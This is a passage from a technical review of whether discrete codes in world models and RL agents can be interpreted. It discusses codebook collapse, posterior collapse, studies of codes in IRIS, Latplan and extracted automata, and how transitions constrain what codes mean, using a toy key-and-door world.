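But a higher perplexity doesn't always mean a better code. In the key-and-door world, suppose again that the four states have frequencies of 48%, 32%, 12% and 8%. A code with one entry per state has a perplexity of 3.2. Another code could merge the two rarest states and split the most common one into equal halves, according to where the agent stands. Its frequencies would be 24%, 24%, 32% and 20%, and its perplexity would be 3.9, close to the maximum of 4. But the agent has no key in the two rarest states, so this code would no longer record whether the door is open in those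 states.

### A moving encoder or a mismatch?

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*, attribute collapse to a mismatch between the distributions of the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries. In a simple experiment, they drew outputs from one disc and entries from another of the same size. Between the setting with the discs far apart and the one where they coincided, codebook usage rose from 2% to 100%, perplexity rose from 3.8 to 344.9, and the average squared distance from an output to its nearest entry fell from 1.19 to 0.05.

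They also prove a theorem about entries drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough outputs, nearly all entries are used, and with enough entries, the quantisation error becomes arbitrarily small. Both hold if and only if the entries and the outputs occupy the same region of space, apart from its boundary.

The moving encoder can't be the only cause of collapse, although *Beyond Stationarity* calls it the fundamental one. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated encoder outputs whose distribution never changed, and standard methods still did badly when the codebook started far from the outputs. Fang and colleagues report a similar result for real images in their comparison of vector, product and scalar quantisation. With a frozen, pretrained encoder, plain vector quantisation used only 0.2% of 65,536 codebook entries.

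Codebook usage can also fall when the entries start in good positions. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues first trained an autoencoder without a codebook, then used k-means to place the entries close to the encoder's outputs. Usage still fell once training resumed with the codebook in place. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since entries go unused when they don't match the encoder's outputs, and that mismatch can come from a bad starting position or from the encoder's outputs moving away during training.

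*Beyond Stationarity* also predicts that larger batches help, because each step then updates more entries. In its experiment, larger batches did give better reconstructions. But the published curves show only image quality for a codebook of 64 entries, so they are weak evidence about codebook usage.

### Remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Reported usage |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling unused entries along (Lu and colleagues, *Beyond Stationarity*) | An extra loss term also moves unselected entries towards the encoder's outputs, with more weight on nearby ones | 100% of 8,912 entries |
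| TransVQ (the same paper) | A small trainable network transforms the whole codebook, so each update can move every entry | 100% of 8,912 entries |
| NSVQ (Lu and colleagues) | A similar pull, plus replacement of inactive entries. Later, training freezes the encoder | 100% of 65,536 entries, up from 1.4% |
| Wasserstein VQ (Fang and colleagues, 2026) | An extra loss term moves the codebook until its mean and covariance match those of the encoder's outputs | 100% of 16,384 entries, up from 2.5% |
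| Resets (Reyhanian and Wiskott) | An entry with fewer than two selections over ten batches moves to an average of recent encoder outputs | Perplexity rose |
| Finite scalar quantisation | The model rounds each of a few coordinates to fixed levels, so there are no learned entries to fall behind | 100% of 64,000 codes in the NSVQ tests |

The first two results come from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. The figures for NSVQ, Wasserstein VQ and finite scalar quantisation come from ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. For Wasserstein VQ, perplexity rose from 361 to 15,539, so the model used its 16,384 entries fairly evenly.

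Full usage is no longer hard to achieve. On CelebA-HQ, two older methods reached it too. One makes each entry a running average of the outputs assigned to it, and the other, SimVQ, transforms the whole codebook with a single learned matrix. Their reconstructions differed all the same. With the largest codebook and 64-dimensional entries, the running-average method had a reconstruction FID of 19.4 and SimVQ one of 14.4, compared with 14.0 and 13.7 for the two new methods. (This score compares the statistics of original and reconstructed images, and lower is better.)

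Fang and colleagues examined the relation between usage and quality more directly by giving many quantisers the same encoder outputs. Finite scalar quantisation used all its codes but had a higher average quantisation error (0.272) than the running-average method (0.217), which used only 65.5% of its codes. Across the methods tested, the rank correlation with reconstruction FID was 0.996 for quantisation error but only −0.54 for usage, so full usage is an unreliable sign even of good reconstruction.

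### Which states share a code?

Suppose the key-and-door world has a third fact, whether the light is on, which makes eight states. A model assigns each picture one code, and after collapse it uses only five codes. Some states must therefore share a code, and there are 1,050 ways to sort eight states into five groups, ignoring how the codes are numbered.

Only 86 of these groupings let us tell from the code whether the door is open, because in the others at least one group contains both open and shut doors. Only four preserve both the door and the light, and none preserves all three facts.

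The 1,050 groupings do not all give the model the same reconstruction error. With one index per picture, this error is the k-means objective measured on the pixels, so merging two states raises it by an amount that depends on how much their pictures differ and how often each state occurs, not on how much the distinction matters for a task.

Suppose the light changes 2,000 pixels by one unit each, the door changes 400 others and the key changes 4 others, and the eight combinations of light, door and key are equally common. With five codes, the best groupings merge three of the four pairs of states that differ only in the key, for an average squared error of 0.75. There are four ways to do this, and every other grouping has an error above 25. In all four, the code preserves the door and the light, but it shows whether the agent has the key in only one of the four combinations of door and light.

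If the states are not equally common, their frequencies determine where the key remains visible. Merging two states with frequencies *p* and *q* that differ only in the key adds 4*pq*/(*p* + *q*) to the error, so merging a rare state with a common one adds little error. The increase is 0.2 if both states have a frequency of 10%, but about 0.04 if one has 19% and the other 1%.

This could be a serious problem for an agent that unlocks the door soon after picking up the key. The agent would rarely be holding the key while the door is shut, so the model would probably merge that state with "no key, door shut". But these are the two states the agent most needs to distinguish, since it should go to the door in one and look for the key in the other.

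Training also may not find the best grouping. The five live codes may be those that happened to be near the encoder's outputs as those outputs shifted during training. The result can then be worse than the calculation suggests, for the door and the light as well as the key.

Collapse does less harm in models that assign a grid of indices to each picture. Five live codes in a 32 × 32 grid still allow $5^{1024}$ combinations, more than enough for eight states. In the ImageNet tests of Wasserstein VQ, each picture had 256 indices. A perplexity of 361 limits them to about 2,175 bits per picture, compared with 3,584 bits for a fully and evenly used codebook. Raising codebook usage from 2.5% to 100% lowered the reconstruction loss by only 18%. So collapse on a grid need not merge whole scenes, but it may still give the same code to patches that look nearly alike, such as two that differ only by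 a small key.

### When there are more codes than states

Collapse isn't always harmful. If a codebook has 512 entries and the world has four states, a model that uses exactly four of them could be ideal, provided each entry covers one state. Making it use all 512 would split the states among many codes.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any quantiser with the lowest possible error uses all its codes, as long as no codebook of that size can reproduce the data exactly. This is because an unused code can always lower the error by splitting an existing group in two. The group's members need only differ in some way, and the difference may be noise or the agent's position. With 512 codes and four states, each state would have 128 codes on average, and an interpreter would have to label all of them.

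In plain vector quantisation, the nominal size of the codebook is a poor predictor of how many codes the model will use. In ImageNet tests by Fang and colleagues, a plain VQ-VAE used roughly 400 codes whether its codebook contained 16,384, 50,000 or 100,000 entries.

### Posterior collapse is a different failure

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) can suffer from posterior collapse, which is directly linked to identifiability. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$ of the latent variable *z* collapses if it equals the prior $p(z)$ for every picture *x*, so that the picture contains no information about *z*.

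Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that this happens if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. By this they mean that, in the trained model with parameters $\hat\theta$, the data are equally probable under all values of the latent variable:

$$p(x \mid z; \hat\theta) = p(x \mid z'; \hat\theta) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

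The proof uses Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior proportional to $p(z)\,p(x \mid z; \hat\theta)$. If the likelihood $p(x \mid z; \hat\theta)$ is the same for every *z*, the posterior is proportional to the prior. The two are then equal because both sum to one. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the likelihood cannot depend on *z*.

Wang and colleagues give an example with 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters. The model uses a binary code to select one of two normal distributions, draws a continuous vector from it, and passes the vector through a very flexible decoder. In one optimal fit, each value of the code corresponds to a cluster. In another, both values select the same normal distribution, and the decoder produces both clusters from that distribution alone. The two fits are equally good, but the code is informative only in the first. They conclude that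 posterior collapse is a problem of the model and the data, and that it can occur even with exact inference.

The theorem doesn't imply that a collapsed codebook is non-identifiable. A VQ-VAE's encoder selects one entry with certainty, while the prior used in training gives every entry the same probability, so the encoder's distribution over codes never equals the prior, however many entries are dead. The live codes also produce different pictures, so the condition for non-identifiability isn't met.

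The causes differ too. In the example with two clusters, the collapsed model fits the data as well as any model can. But a codebook with dead entries usually has a higher quantisation error than the lowest possible, according to the result by Fang and colleagues. Codebook collapse is therefore mainly a failure of training.

The usual measures of codebook collapse can also miss posterior collapse. If an encoder draws its codes at random and its posterior has collapsed to a uniform prior, it draws every code equally often, whatever the picture shows. Usage is then 100% and perplexity is at its maximum, although the code contains no information about the picture.

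"Identifiable" also means something weaker in this theorem than in the results on recovering factors. Wang and colleagues require only that different codes produce different data at one fixed setting of the parameters, and they build a VAE that guarantees this by making the map from codes to data distributions one-to-one. In the key-and-door world, a decoder that receives *a* and *a* XOR *b* meets this condition even though its second coordinate doesn't stand for the door, because it produces a different picture for each of the four codes.

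### What full usage leaves undetermined

When some codebook entries are dead, states have to share the remaining codes. Keeping every entry live removes this cause of merging, but the model can still merge states because it assigns its codes to the differences that affect the reconstruction most. A fully used codebook can therefore have hundreds of codes for the agent's position and none that distinguish a tiny key from an empty floor.

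Full usage does not prevent relabelling or recombination. Usage and perplexity depend only on how common the codes are, and any one-to-one recoding leaves the list of frequencies unchanged. If the four states of the key-and-door world are equally common, all 24 two-bit codings, including the 16 mixed ones, have 100% usage and a perplexity of 4.

The remedies can't resolve this ambiguity because they act on the positions of codebook entries relative to the encoder's outputs and use no information about which property of a picture an output represents. Finite scalar quantisation has no learned entries and gives each code several coordinates with fixed levels, but the encoder can still mix properties of the picture across those coordinates.

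Even when a codebook is fully used, a code's meaning can change during a single training run. In the learning-rate experiment, Lu and colleagues measured how many image positions changed their code between successive saved versions of the model. In the protected models, this number rose with the encoder's learning rate, while usage and image quality stayed nearly constant. Resets can change a code's meaning more abruptly, since they move a codebook entry to a new place, where its code may cover entirely different inputs. Labels assigned to codes partway through training may therefore be wrong by the end.

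## What have tests of codes in trained agents found?

Few researchers have checked what individual codes stand for in a trained agent. In the most direct test, most codes had no consistent meaning. Studies of other networks have found codes that closely match known states, so learned codes can be easy to interpret under some conditions.

### The codes of an agent that plays Crafter

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues examined IRIS, an agent that Vincent Micheli, Eloi Alonso and François Fleuret introduced in 2022. In IRIS, a VQ-VAE with 512 codebook entries turns each picture into a grid of codes, and a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict the next codes. The agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

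After training, the researchers recorded 127,434 transitions from 714 episodes and analysed the codes in four steps:

1. They applied Grad-CAM, which uses a network's activations and gradients to estimate which pixels matter, to one code at a time while masking out the others. The result is a heatmap over the picture.
2. They cut out the regions with high values and discarded very small ones.
3. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on photographs, to turn every crop into a vector.
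4. For each code, they averaged these vectors and measured how similar the individual crops were to the average.

The researchers dropped the 90% of heatmaps that were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 heatmaps, about 1.6 per transition, covered 477 of the 512 codes.

The heatmaps of a given code usually covered the same region of the picture, especially for common codes, but the contents of that region varied. For most codes, the crops were hardly more alike than randomly chosen ones. A few codes mainly picked out stone, grass or water, and code 46 picked out the numbers in the agent's inventory. Eaton and colleagues plotted the crops of ten highly consistent codes, and even among these, only a few formed tight clusters. Some formed several clusters, which suggests that they have several meanings.

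They also looked for meaning in pairs of codes. When codes 344 and 424 appeared together, the crops for each code were very consistent, and the same was true of codes 273 and 507. But each pair occurred in only about 0.1% of observations, and 344 and 424 appeared together in only one episode. Successive pictures within an episode look alike anyway.

### What could explain the inconsistency?

Eaton and colleagues blame a lack of constraints. The model has to reconstruct the whole picture from all the codes together, and its encoder is so deep that every vector in the grid depends on the entire picture. Training therefore doesn't push the model to reserve a code for each object. This explanation fits the sparse-graph theorems, which show that separate factors can be recovered when what each one can influence is limited. However, the researchers did not test it by training an encoder in which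 each vector depends on a smaller part of the picture.

The heatmaps suggest another possible cause. If a code is tied mainly to a place on the screen, its crops will show whatever is there. That could also explain why the inventory code succeeded, since Crafter always displays the inventory in the same part of the screen.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement. ResNet50 was trained on photographs, whereas Crafter has coarse pixel graphics. If the classifier barely distinguishes the game's objects, even a perfectly consistent code will score little better than random crops. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the published examples, the crops for most codes also look different from one another to a human. But the results cover only the tenth of cases with a usable heatmap, and they come from one architecture, one game and one method of attributing importance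 to pixels.

Tests that change latent values gradually can miss the effect of discrete codes. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) measured how much such changes affected the output of several autoencoders. For a VQ-VAE on simple shapes, the effect was close to zero, although its decoder depends entirely on the codes. The model had moved each changed value back to the nearest codebook entry. The paper proposes swapping whole codes instead.

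Splitting one object across several codes also doesn't lower the consistency score. If twenty codes all stood for grass, each would count as consistent. A low score could mean either that a code merges several objects or that its meaning changes with the codes around it.

Inconsistent meaning also doesn't prove non-identifiability. If a two-code model of the key-and-door world always records the large door, the data and the objective determine its grouping, even though each code covers states with and without the key. Conversely, a coordinate for "door open" and one for "exactly one of the two facts holds" can both be perfectly consistent, although the training data don't determine which one the model learns. Testing for non-identifiability in Crafter would require retraining the agent from several random starts and comparing the codes, but Eaton and colleagues analysed only one trained model.

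### The same architecture in simpler games

Despite the Crafter result, the codes as a whole may still carry information about the game. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested IRIS on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, where the model describes each picture with a 4 × 4 grid of codes. Zhang trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, on 10,000 frames per game. The probes' score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

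In Breakout, probes on the transformer's layers predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. The transformer gets its information about the picture from the codes, so the codes must carry much of the ball's position. A probe on the raw pixels failed, with an $R^2$ of −1.31, as did one on an untrained model. The ball's vertical position was harder to recover (0.58). Probes for the paddle's position and the score reached more than 0.99, but a probe on raw pixels did almost as well, so these results don't show that training organised the information. In Pong, the $R^2$ for the ball's position was at least 0.95.

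Zhang also shifted the transformer's internal state along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted codes more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but it is weak evidence, because the correlation doesn't show whether the ball moved in the prediction, and the paper reports no comparison with shifts in random directions.

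In another test, Zhang replaced the code at one grid position at a time. In Breakout, replacing the code at the position covering the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. This identifies an important place in the picture, but not what any of the 512 codes means there. The results for Atari and Crafter are therefore compatible, since a set of codes can determine where the ball is even if no single code stands for a ball.

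### Codes that match states and topics

The best evidence for meaningful individual codes comes from language models. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to the layers of trained transformers. Each codebook replaces an activation vector with the sum of the *k* most similar code vectors. They then continued training with the usual loss for predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or digit), plus a term that keeps the code vectors close to the activations they replace.

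They first used data whose hidden states they knew. The data came from a finite-state machine with 100 states, which moved from each state to one of ten others with equal probability. The transformer received each state as a two-digit number, one digit at a time. In the version they analysed, every codebook had 10,000 codes and *k* was 1. Each feed-forward layer had one codebook, so it used one code per token. Each attention layer had four codebooks, one for each of its parallel units (heads), so it used four codes per token.

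Some codes became active only at the second digit of one particular state. As state detectors, these codes had an average precision (the share of activations that were correct) of 97.1%. The best single neurons averaged 70.5% precision when their thresholds were set to find the same share of the true cases.

Tamkin and colleagues then took 500 random transitions and replaced the active codes in the feed-forward layers with those for a different state. The network's predictions shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Swapping a code in only one of these layers had a much smaller effect, so the network represents the state across several layers. These swaps are stronger evidence than heatmaps because they test whether a code has the effect on predictions expected of the state the researchers assigned to it.

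The codebooks impaired this model, which produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original network. Models with larger *k*, or with codebooks only in the attention layers, came much closer to the original.

The researchers also tested two models of natural language, one trained on children's stories and the other on Wikipedia articles. They looked for codes that were active on more than half of the words in a text, kept those that seemed to follow a topic, and switched them on while the model wrote. A simple word-based classifier then checked whether the topic appeared:

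| Topic | Model | Texts mentioning the topic before | After, one code per codebook | After, all codes in the affected codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | Stories | 2.5% | 65% | |
| Fire | Stories | 2.5% | 100% | |
| Football | Wikipedia | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Song | Wikipedia | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

So the codes influence the topic, but each topic had several codes, eight for dragons and sixteen for fire, spread over different parts of the network. Looking only at the word where a code is active can also be misleading. For example, a code related to fighting became active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found a related effect of context. Between 28% and 76% of content tokens, depending on the model and data set, usually received different codes in texts with different labels.

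Several differences could explain why these codes look much better than those in Crafter. Tamkin and colleagues searched for codes that matched a state or topic, whereas Eaton and colleagues scored every code with usable heatmaps. Training on the finite-state machine also strongly favors distinguishing states, because the current state determines which states can come next. IRIS instead learns its codes by reconstructing pictures, and small but important objects may have little effect on the loss.

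The number of codes per input also matters. With *k* = 1, each codebook assigns one index to a token, so recombining codes only renames them. With 10,000 codes for 100 states, a codebook also doesn't have to merge states. IRIS represents an image with a grid of codes, so it can spread an object over several of them.

### Latplan and unstable symbols

A more basic failure occurs when the same scene receives different codes at different times. This problem appeared in Latplan, a planner that Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga published in 2018. Latplan receives pairs of pictures showing a puzzle before and after a move. An autoencoder turns each picture into a list of bits, and a conventional planning program searches for a sequence of moves that leads from the starting picture's bits to the goal's. The decoder then turns the plan back into pictures.

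Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some bits flipped at random even though the reconstructions were almost perfect. They call this the symbol stability problem. The planner treats different lists of bits as different states, so it may search the same situation repeatedly. It may also fail to find a plan because its moves lead to one encoding of the goal and the goal picture was encoded as another.

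The unstable bits are ones the decoder ignores. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, explain how a standard loss makes them unstable. Let *q* be the probability that the encoder sets a bit to 1, and let ε be the probability that the prior gives to 1. The penalty for departing from the prior is

$$-H(q) + \alpha q - \log(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

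where $H(q)$ is the entropy, which is largest at *q* = ½. With the usual prior, ε = ½, α is zero and the penalty is lowest at *q* = ½. A bit that doesn't affect the reconstruction therefore settles at the boundary between 0 and 1, where sampling or slight noise in the picture can flip it. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.1. If the program then always picks the more probable value, the unused bit stays at 0.

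The 2019 paper used a similar remedy called zero-suppression, which adds a penalty for every bit that is 1. It also reports that the original Latplan program had the wrong sign in front of the penalty for departing from the prior. This mistake had rewarded bits that were less random and made the system more stable.

On a puzzle with handwritten digits and 100 available bits, zero-suppression reduced the average variance of the bits under noise from 0.0086 to 0.0000037. (A bit that is 0 or 1 equally often has a variance of 0.25.) Planning improved as well. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 when the start and goal pictures contained Gaussian noise:

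| Available bits | All moves supplied: original | All moves supplied: zero-suppressed | Moves learned: original | Moves learned: zero-suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 43 | 47 | 71 |
| 64 | 6 | 48 | 29 | 81 |
| 100 | 6 | 33 | 24 | 62 |

Both versions solved every problem when the researchers supplied all moves and used pictures without noise, so the failures in the corresponding noisy tests come from the effect of noise on the codes. The learned model of moves works better with noise, perhaps because it can compute the next state from any list of bits. The list of supplied moves contains only the bits of clean pictures.

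Asai and Kajino conclude that the strength of the new penalty is easy to choose, but their planning results only partly support this. With 100 bits, noise and all moves supplied, the system solved 33 problems at the strength shown in the table, 12 at a lower strength and 2 at the lowest, compared with 6 for the original system.

Stability also doesn't determine what a bit means. In the key-and-door world, a bit that always equals *a* XOR *b* is perfectly stable. Zero-suppression favours some codes over others, but not necessarily the intended one. With independent probabilities of 80% for the key and 60% for the open door, as before, bits for "no key" and "door shut" contain 0.6 ones on average. If a third bit is available, the model can encode the most common state as 000 and give each of the other three states its own bit. That code averages 0.52 ones, so the penalty alone favours bits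 for whole states over bits for separate facts.

Networks don't always use such possibilities. In a puzzle with a 4 × 4 grid of lights, the zero-suppressed autoencoder used exactly 16 of its 100 bits, the minimum for the $2^{16}$ possible states. With more active bits, it could have represented each state with far fewer ones. This suggests that training also favours codes that are simple to compute, though the count alone doesn't show that each bit corresponds to one light. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that Latplan's bits may not match human concepts, so the system presents its plans as pictures.

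### Automata extracted from policies

Another line of work adds discrete codes to an agent after training. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, started from policies with a continuous memory. They trained one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the observation features, each with a bottleneck whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted both into the policy, so all information about memory and observations had to pass through the codes. They then used recordings of the new policy to build a Moore machine, a table that gives an action for each state and the next state for each pair of state and observation.

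The last step was minimization, which merges states that lead to the same behaviour. In tests with known machines, this often removed the arbitrary part of the code. For a task that requires both memory and observations, the extracted machine had between 23 and 91 states, depending on the bottleneck sizes. Minimization reduced it to the correct ten states in three of four cases. In the fourth, where the policy was slightly inaccurate, 50 states remained. For six of seven small formal languages, the method also recovered the known machine with at least one bottleneck size.

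A complete machine has a unique smallest equivalent, apart from the names of its states. Splitting is therefore harmless if we know all the transitions and care only about behaviour. But a machine built from recordings usually lacks some transitions, because the agent never met certain observations in certain states. Several different machines of the smallest size may then fit the same recordings.

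In Koul and colleagues' Atari experiments, the minimized machine for Pong had three or four states, depending on the bottleneck, but always reached the maximum score of 21. For Bowling, machines with 24 and 33 states scored the same as each other. In Breakout, the discrete policy scored 377 to 423, compared with 773 for the original. The bottleneck had reconstructed rare situations badly, and the agent no longer pressed the button that continues the game after the first board. The researchers left interpreting the Atari states and observation symbols to future work.

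In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that minimization makes the machines harder to interpret. Minimization preserves behaviour, so it can merge situations that look different to a person but call for the same actions. They therefore kept the original states and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They removed branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell.

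In all seven Atari games, researchers could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. A machine for the same game with a different bottleneck started with only 35, so the number of apparent decisions depended partly on the codes the researchers had added.

In Pong, the machine chose between loops of actions according to the ball's starting position, which differed slightly between odd and even rounds. The policy did use this difference, but the choice of loop didn't affect the score. Someone who had correctly worked out what the code stood for could still have overestimated its importance.

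The two papers also describe successful play in Pong in opposite ways. The machine from Koul and colleagues picks each action from the current observation and needs no memory. The pruned machine from Danesh and colleagues follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the observations. Both descriptions can work because the games were deterministic. When every round unfolds in the same way, the current observation and the time elapsed can be worked out from each other, so either is enough to choose the action.

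Observations mattered more in other tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left a machine with four states and two decision points, which depended mainly on the pole's speed and angle. In the spacecraft-landing task, 184 or 230 decision points remained. In randomized versions of the Atari games, most states differed between episodes, and the method did not produce a machine that was easy to analyse.

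### Evidence from newer models

Recent work on discrete world models has mostly focused on performance. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduces a model that represents states as codes and reports that this format has benefits over Dreamer's. None of the paper's three stated contributions concerns what the codes stand for.

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, fitted a small codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model that is not an RL agent, to look for meaning in the codes. The codes were related to the type of action in a video far beyond chance, but only weakly. Knowing the code provided between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the action type, and only five of the eight codes were used.

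A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a discrete world model from several random starts and checks whether each code means the same thing in every run. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model. For example, Kivva and colleagues repeatedly trained models on handwritten digits, but they compared continuous coordinates rather than codes.

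## Can observed transitions fix what a state code or a latent action means?

A model that learns its codes by reconstructing pictures can fail to encode a four-pixel key, because leaving it out barely raises the loss. The key has a much larger effect on what happens next, since an agent can't open the door without it. Codes learned from transitions might therefore preserve differences that codes learned from still pictures miss.

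### Recovering hidden states

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) studies environments in which a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations. In these environments, called block Markov decision processes (block MDPs), the current hidden state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next hidden state. Each hidden state produces observations at random from its own set, and these sets don't overlap, so each observation can come from only one state.

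The key-and-door world fits this description if every picture shows whether the agent has the key. If some don't, the agent can treat its whole history of pictures as the observation. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) do this for a Minecraft example in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*.

The algorithm by Du and colleagues identifies a state by what led to it. Let ν be a distribution over previous states and actions, and let *T* be the transition probability. The backward probability of the pair (*s*, *a*) for a new state *s′* is then

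$$B(s,a\mid s')=\frac{\nu(s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{u,c}\nu(u,c)\,T(s'\mid u,c)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all previous states *u* and actions *c*.

For example, the agent can get to "key, door open" by unlocking the door in "key, door shut" or by picking up the key in "no key, door open". The algorithm goes through an episode one time step at a time:

1. It runs policies that reach every state it has found for the previous step, then takes a random action.
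2. It trains a network to predict, from the new picture alone, which previous code and action led there. The best prediction is the vector of backward probabilities, which is the same for all pictures of one hidden state.
3. It clusters these predictions, and each cluster becomes a code.
4. It estimates the transitions between old and new codes and plans a policy for reaching each new code.

Du and colleagues prove that, given enough episodes, the codes at each time step match the hidden states one-to-one with a small error rate. The number of episodes this takes doesn't depend directly on how many different pictures there are. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent with a good decoder can then plan as if the environment had only its few hidden states.

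This result assumes that every episode starts in the same state, that policies can reach every state often enough, and that the network can represent the correct grouping. It also requires different states at the same time step to have clearly different backward probabilities. This condition always holds if transitions are deterministic, because each state and action then lead to only one new state. Unlike the recovery theorems for still pictures, the result needs no sparse graph or independent pixels.

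The guarantee covers each time step separately. Formally, "door open" after three steps and "door open" after four are different states, so their code numbers need not match. With *M* states at each of *H* steps, there are $(M!)^H$ equally good numberings. An interpreter who wants a single code for "door open" has to match the codes across time steps.

### Which states do transitions leave merged?

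Misra and colleagues call two observations kinematically inseparable if taking any given action leads to the same distribution of next observations from either one, and if both imply the same probabilities for the observation and action that came before. The second condition must hold for every prior distribution over those preceding pairs.

Suppose a lamp in the toy world is lit in a random 80% of pictures, regardless of anything else. We could describe "door open" as one state or as two, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark. Both descriptions predict the same data. Misra and colleagues therefore choose the simpler one, which they call the canonical form. This form leaves the lamp out of the state, even though the lamp is visible in the pictures.

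Their algorithm, HOMER, trains a network to distinguish real transitions from impostors, in which the second observation comes from a different transition. The network may use only the action, a code for the first observation and a code for the second. The best possible estimate of the probability that a transition is real is

$$\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a)+\rho(s')},$$

where *T* is again the transition probability and ρ(*s′*) is how often *s′* occurs in the data. If two pictures share a code as second observations, the network gives them the same estimate for every preceding observation and action. In an optimal network, they must therefore have the same backward probabilities. The converse doesn't hold, because a network with spare codes can use several for one state. The proof thus rules out harmful merging of states with different pasts, but it doesn't rule out splitting.

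HOMER also learns a separate code for the first observation, which should reflect the state's future. The evidence for this code is experimental. In one test, the agent had to choose correctly from ten actions 100 times in a row, which random play does with probability $10^{-100}$. Each step had two good states, which usually required different actions, and a correct action led at random to either of the two good states at the next step. The two states at each step therefore had the same past. The algorithm by Du and colleagues merged them, so it had to take the same action in both, and it failed at every length tested. HOMER solved the task at all lengths, while standard methods with an exploration bonus managed at most 25 steps.

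However, HOMER can keep differences that an interpreter would rather ignore. Suppose the wall colour, red or blue, is chosen at random at the start of each episode. A red room never turns blue, so red and blue pictures have different pasts and futures, and HOMER needs separate codes for them. The algorithm by Du and colleagues would merge the colours, because it starts with a single code and never finds a difference in what led to each colour.

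Misra and colleagues also examine what other training tasks can merge:

| Training task | States that can share a code |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the picture | States whose difference is no more visible than noise |
| Predict the previous action | States that are reachable only by the same action |
| Predict the previous code and action (Du and colleagues) | States with the same past, such as two random starting states |
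| Predict the next code, with no picture or reward to predict | All states |
| Recognize real transitions, with separate codes for past and future (HOMER) | States with the same past and the same future |

In their example for reconstruction, each observation is a string of bits. The first bit gives the state and the others are coin flips. An autoencoder with a one-bit code can do just as well by recording a coin flip as by recording the state. If one state occurs 80% of the time, recording a coin flip is better, because the decoder can guess an unrecorded state and be wrong 20% of the time, but it would be wrong about an unrecorded coin flip half the time. A larger code could store both, so the example exaggerates the danger for an agent such as Dreamer. But it shows why guarantees for codes learned from transitions don't apply to codes learned mainly by reconstruction.

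### Matching a learned graph to a map

Suppose an algorithm has recovered every state and all the transitions between them. The result is a graph whose states have arbitrary names. Matching this graph to a map drawn by a human can name the states without labelled pictures, but only up to the graph's symmetries, which are the permutations of its states that preserve all transitions.

Suppose an agent moves around a ring of four rooms, with one action that moves it clockwise and another that moves it anticlockwise. There are 4! = 24 ways to match four codes to the rooms. If we know which action is which, the transitions rule out all but four, because rotating the codes around the ring leaves the transitions unchanged. If the actions have no names either, we can also reflect the ring and swap clockwise with anticlockwise, so eight matchings remain. More data on movements can't reduce these numbers.

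One landmark is enough to settle the matching if the actions have names. Without named actions, a landmark leaves two possible matchings, and also naming a neighbouring room settles which is right. Naming the opposite room instead doesn't help, because the two matchings differ by a reflection that leaves both the landmark and the opposite room in place.

Transitions can rule out recombined codes if we also require every action to change only one bit. Suppose one action switches the key fact *a* between 0 and 1, another switches the door fact *b*, and both work in every state. The four states again form a ring in which neighbours differ in one fact. Of the 24 codings, only the eight harmless ones meet the requirement. The other 16 use *a* XOR *b* as one of their bits, so at least one of the actions changes both bits.

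*World Action Verifier* (2026) uses a related condition called mechanism sparsity, under which each variable depends directly on only a few others. This condition makes it possible to recover the variables up to their order and a one-to-one transformation of each. But the true actions have to be sparse in the concepts we care about. If one action changed both the key bit *a* and the door bit *b*, and another changed only *b*, requiring one changed bit per action would select *a* and *a* XOR *b* instead of *a* and *b*.

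A less symmetrical world leaves fewer matchings. If the agent needs the key to open or shut the door, the states form a line:

no key, shut – key, shut – key, open – no key, open.

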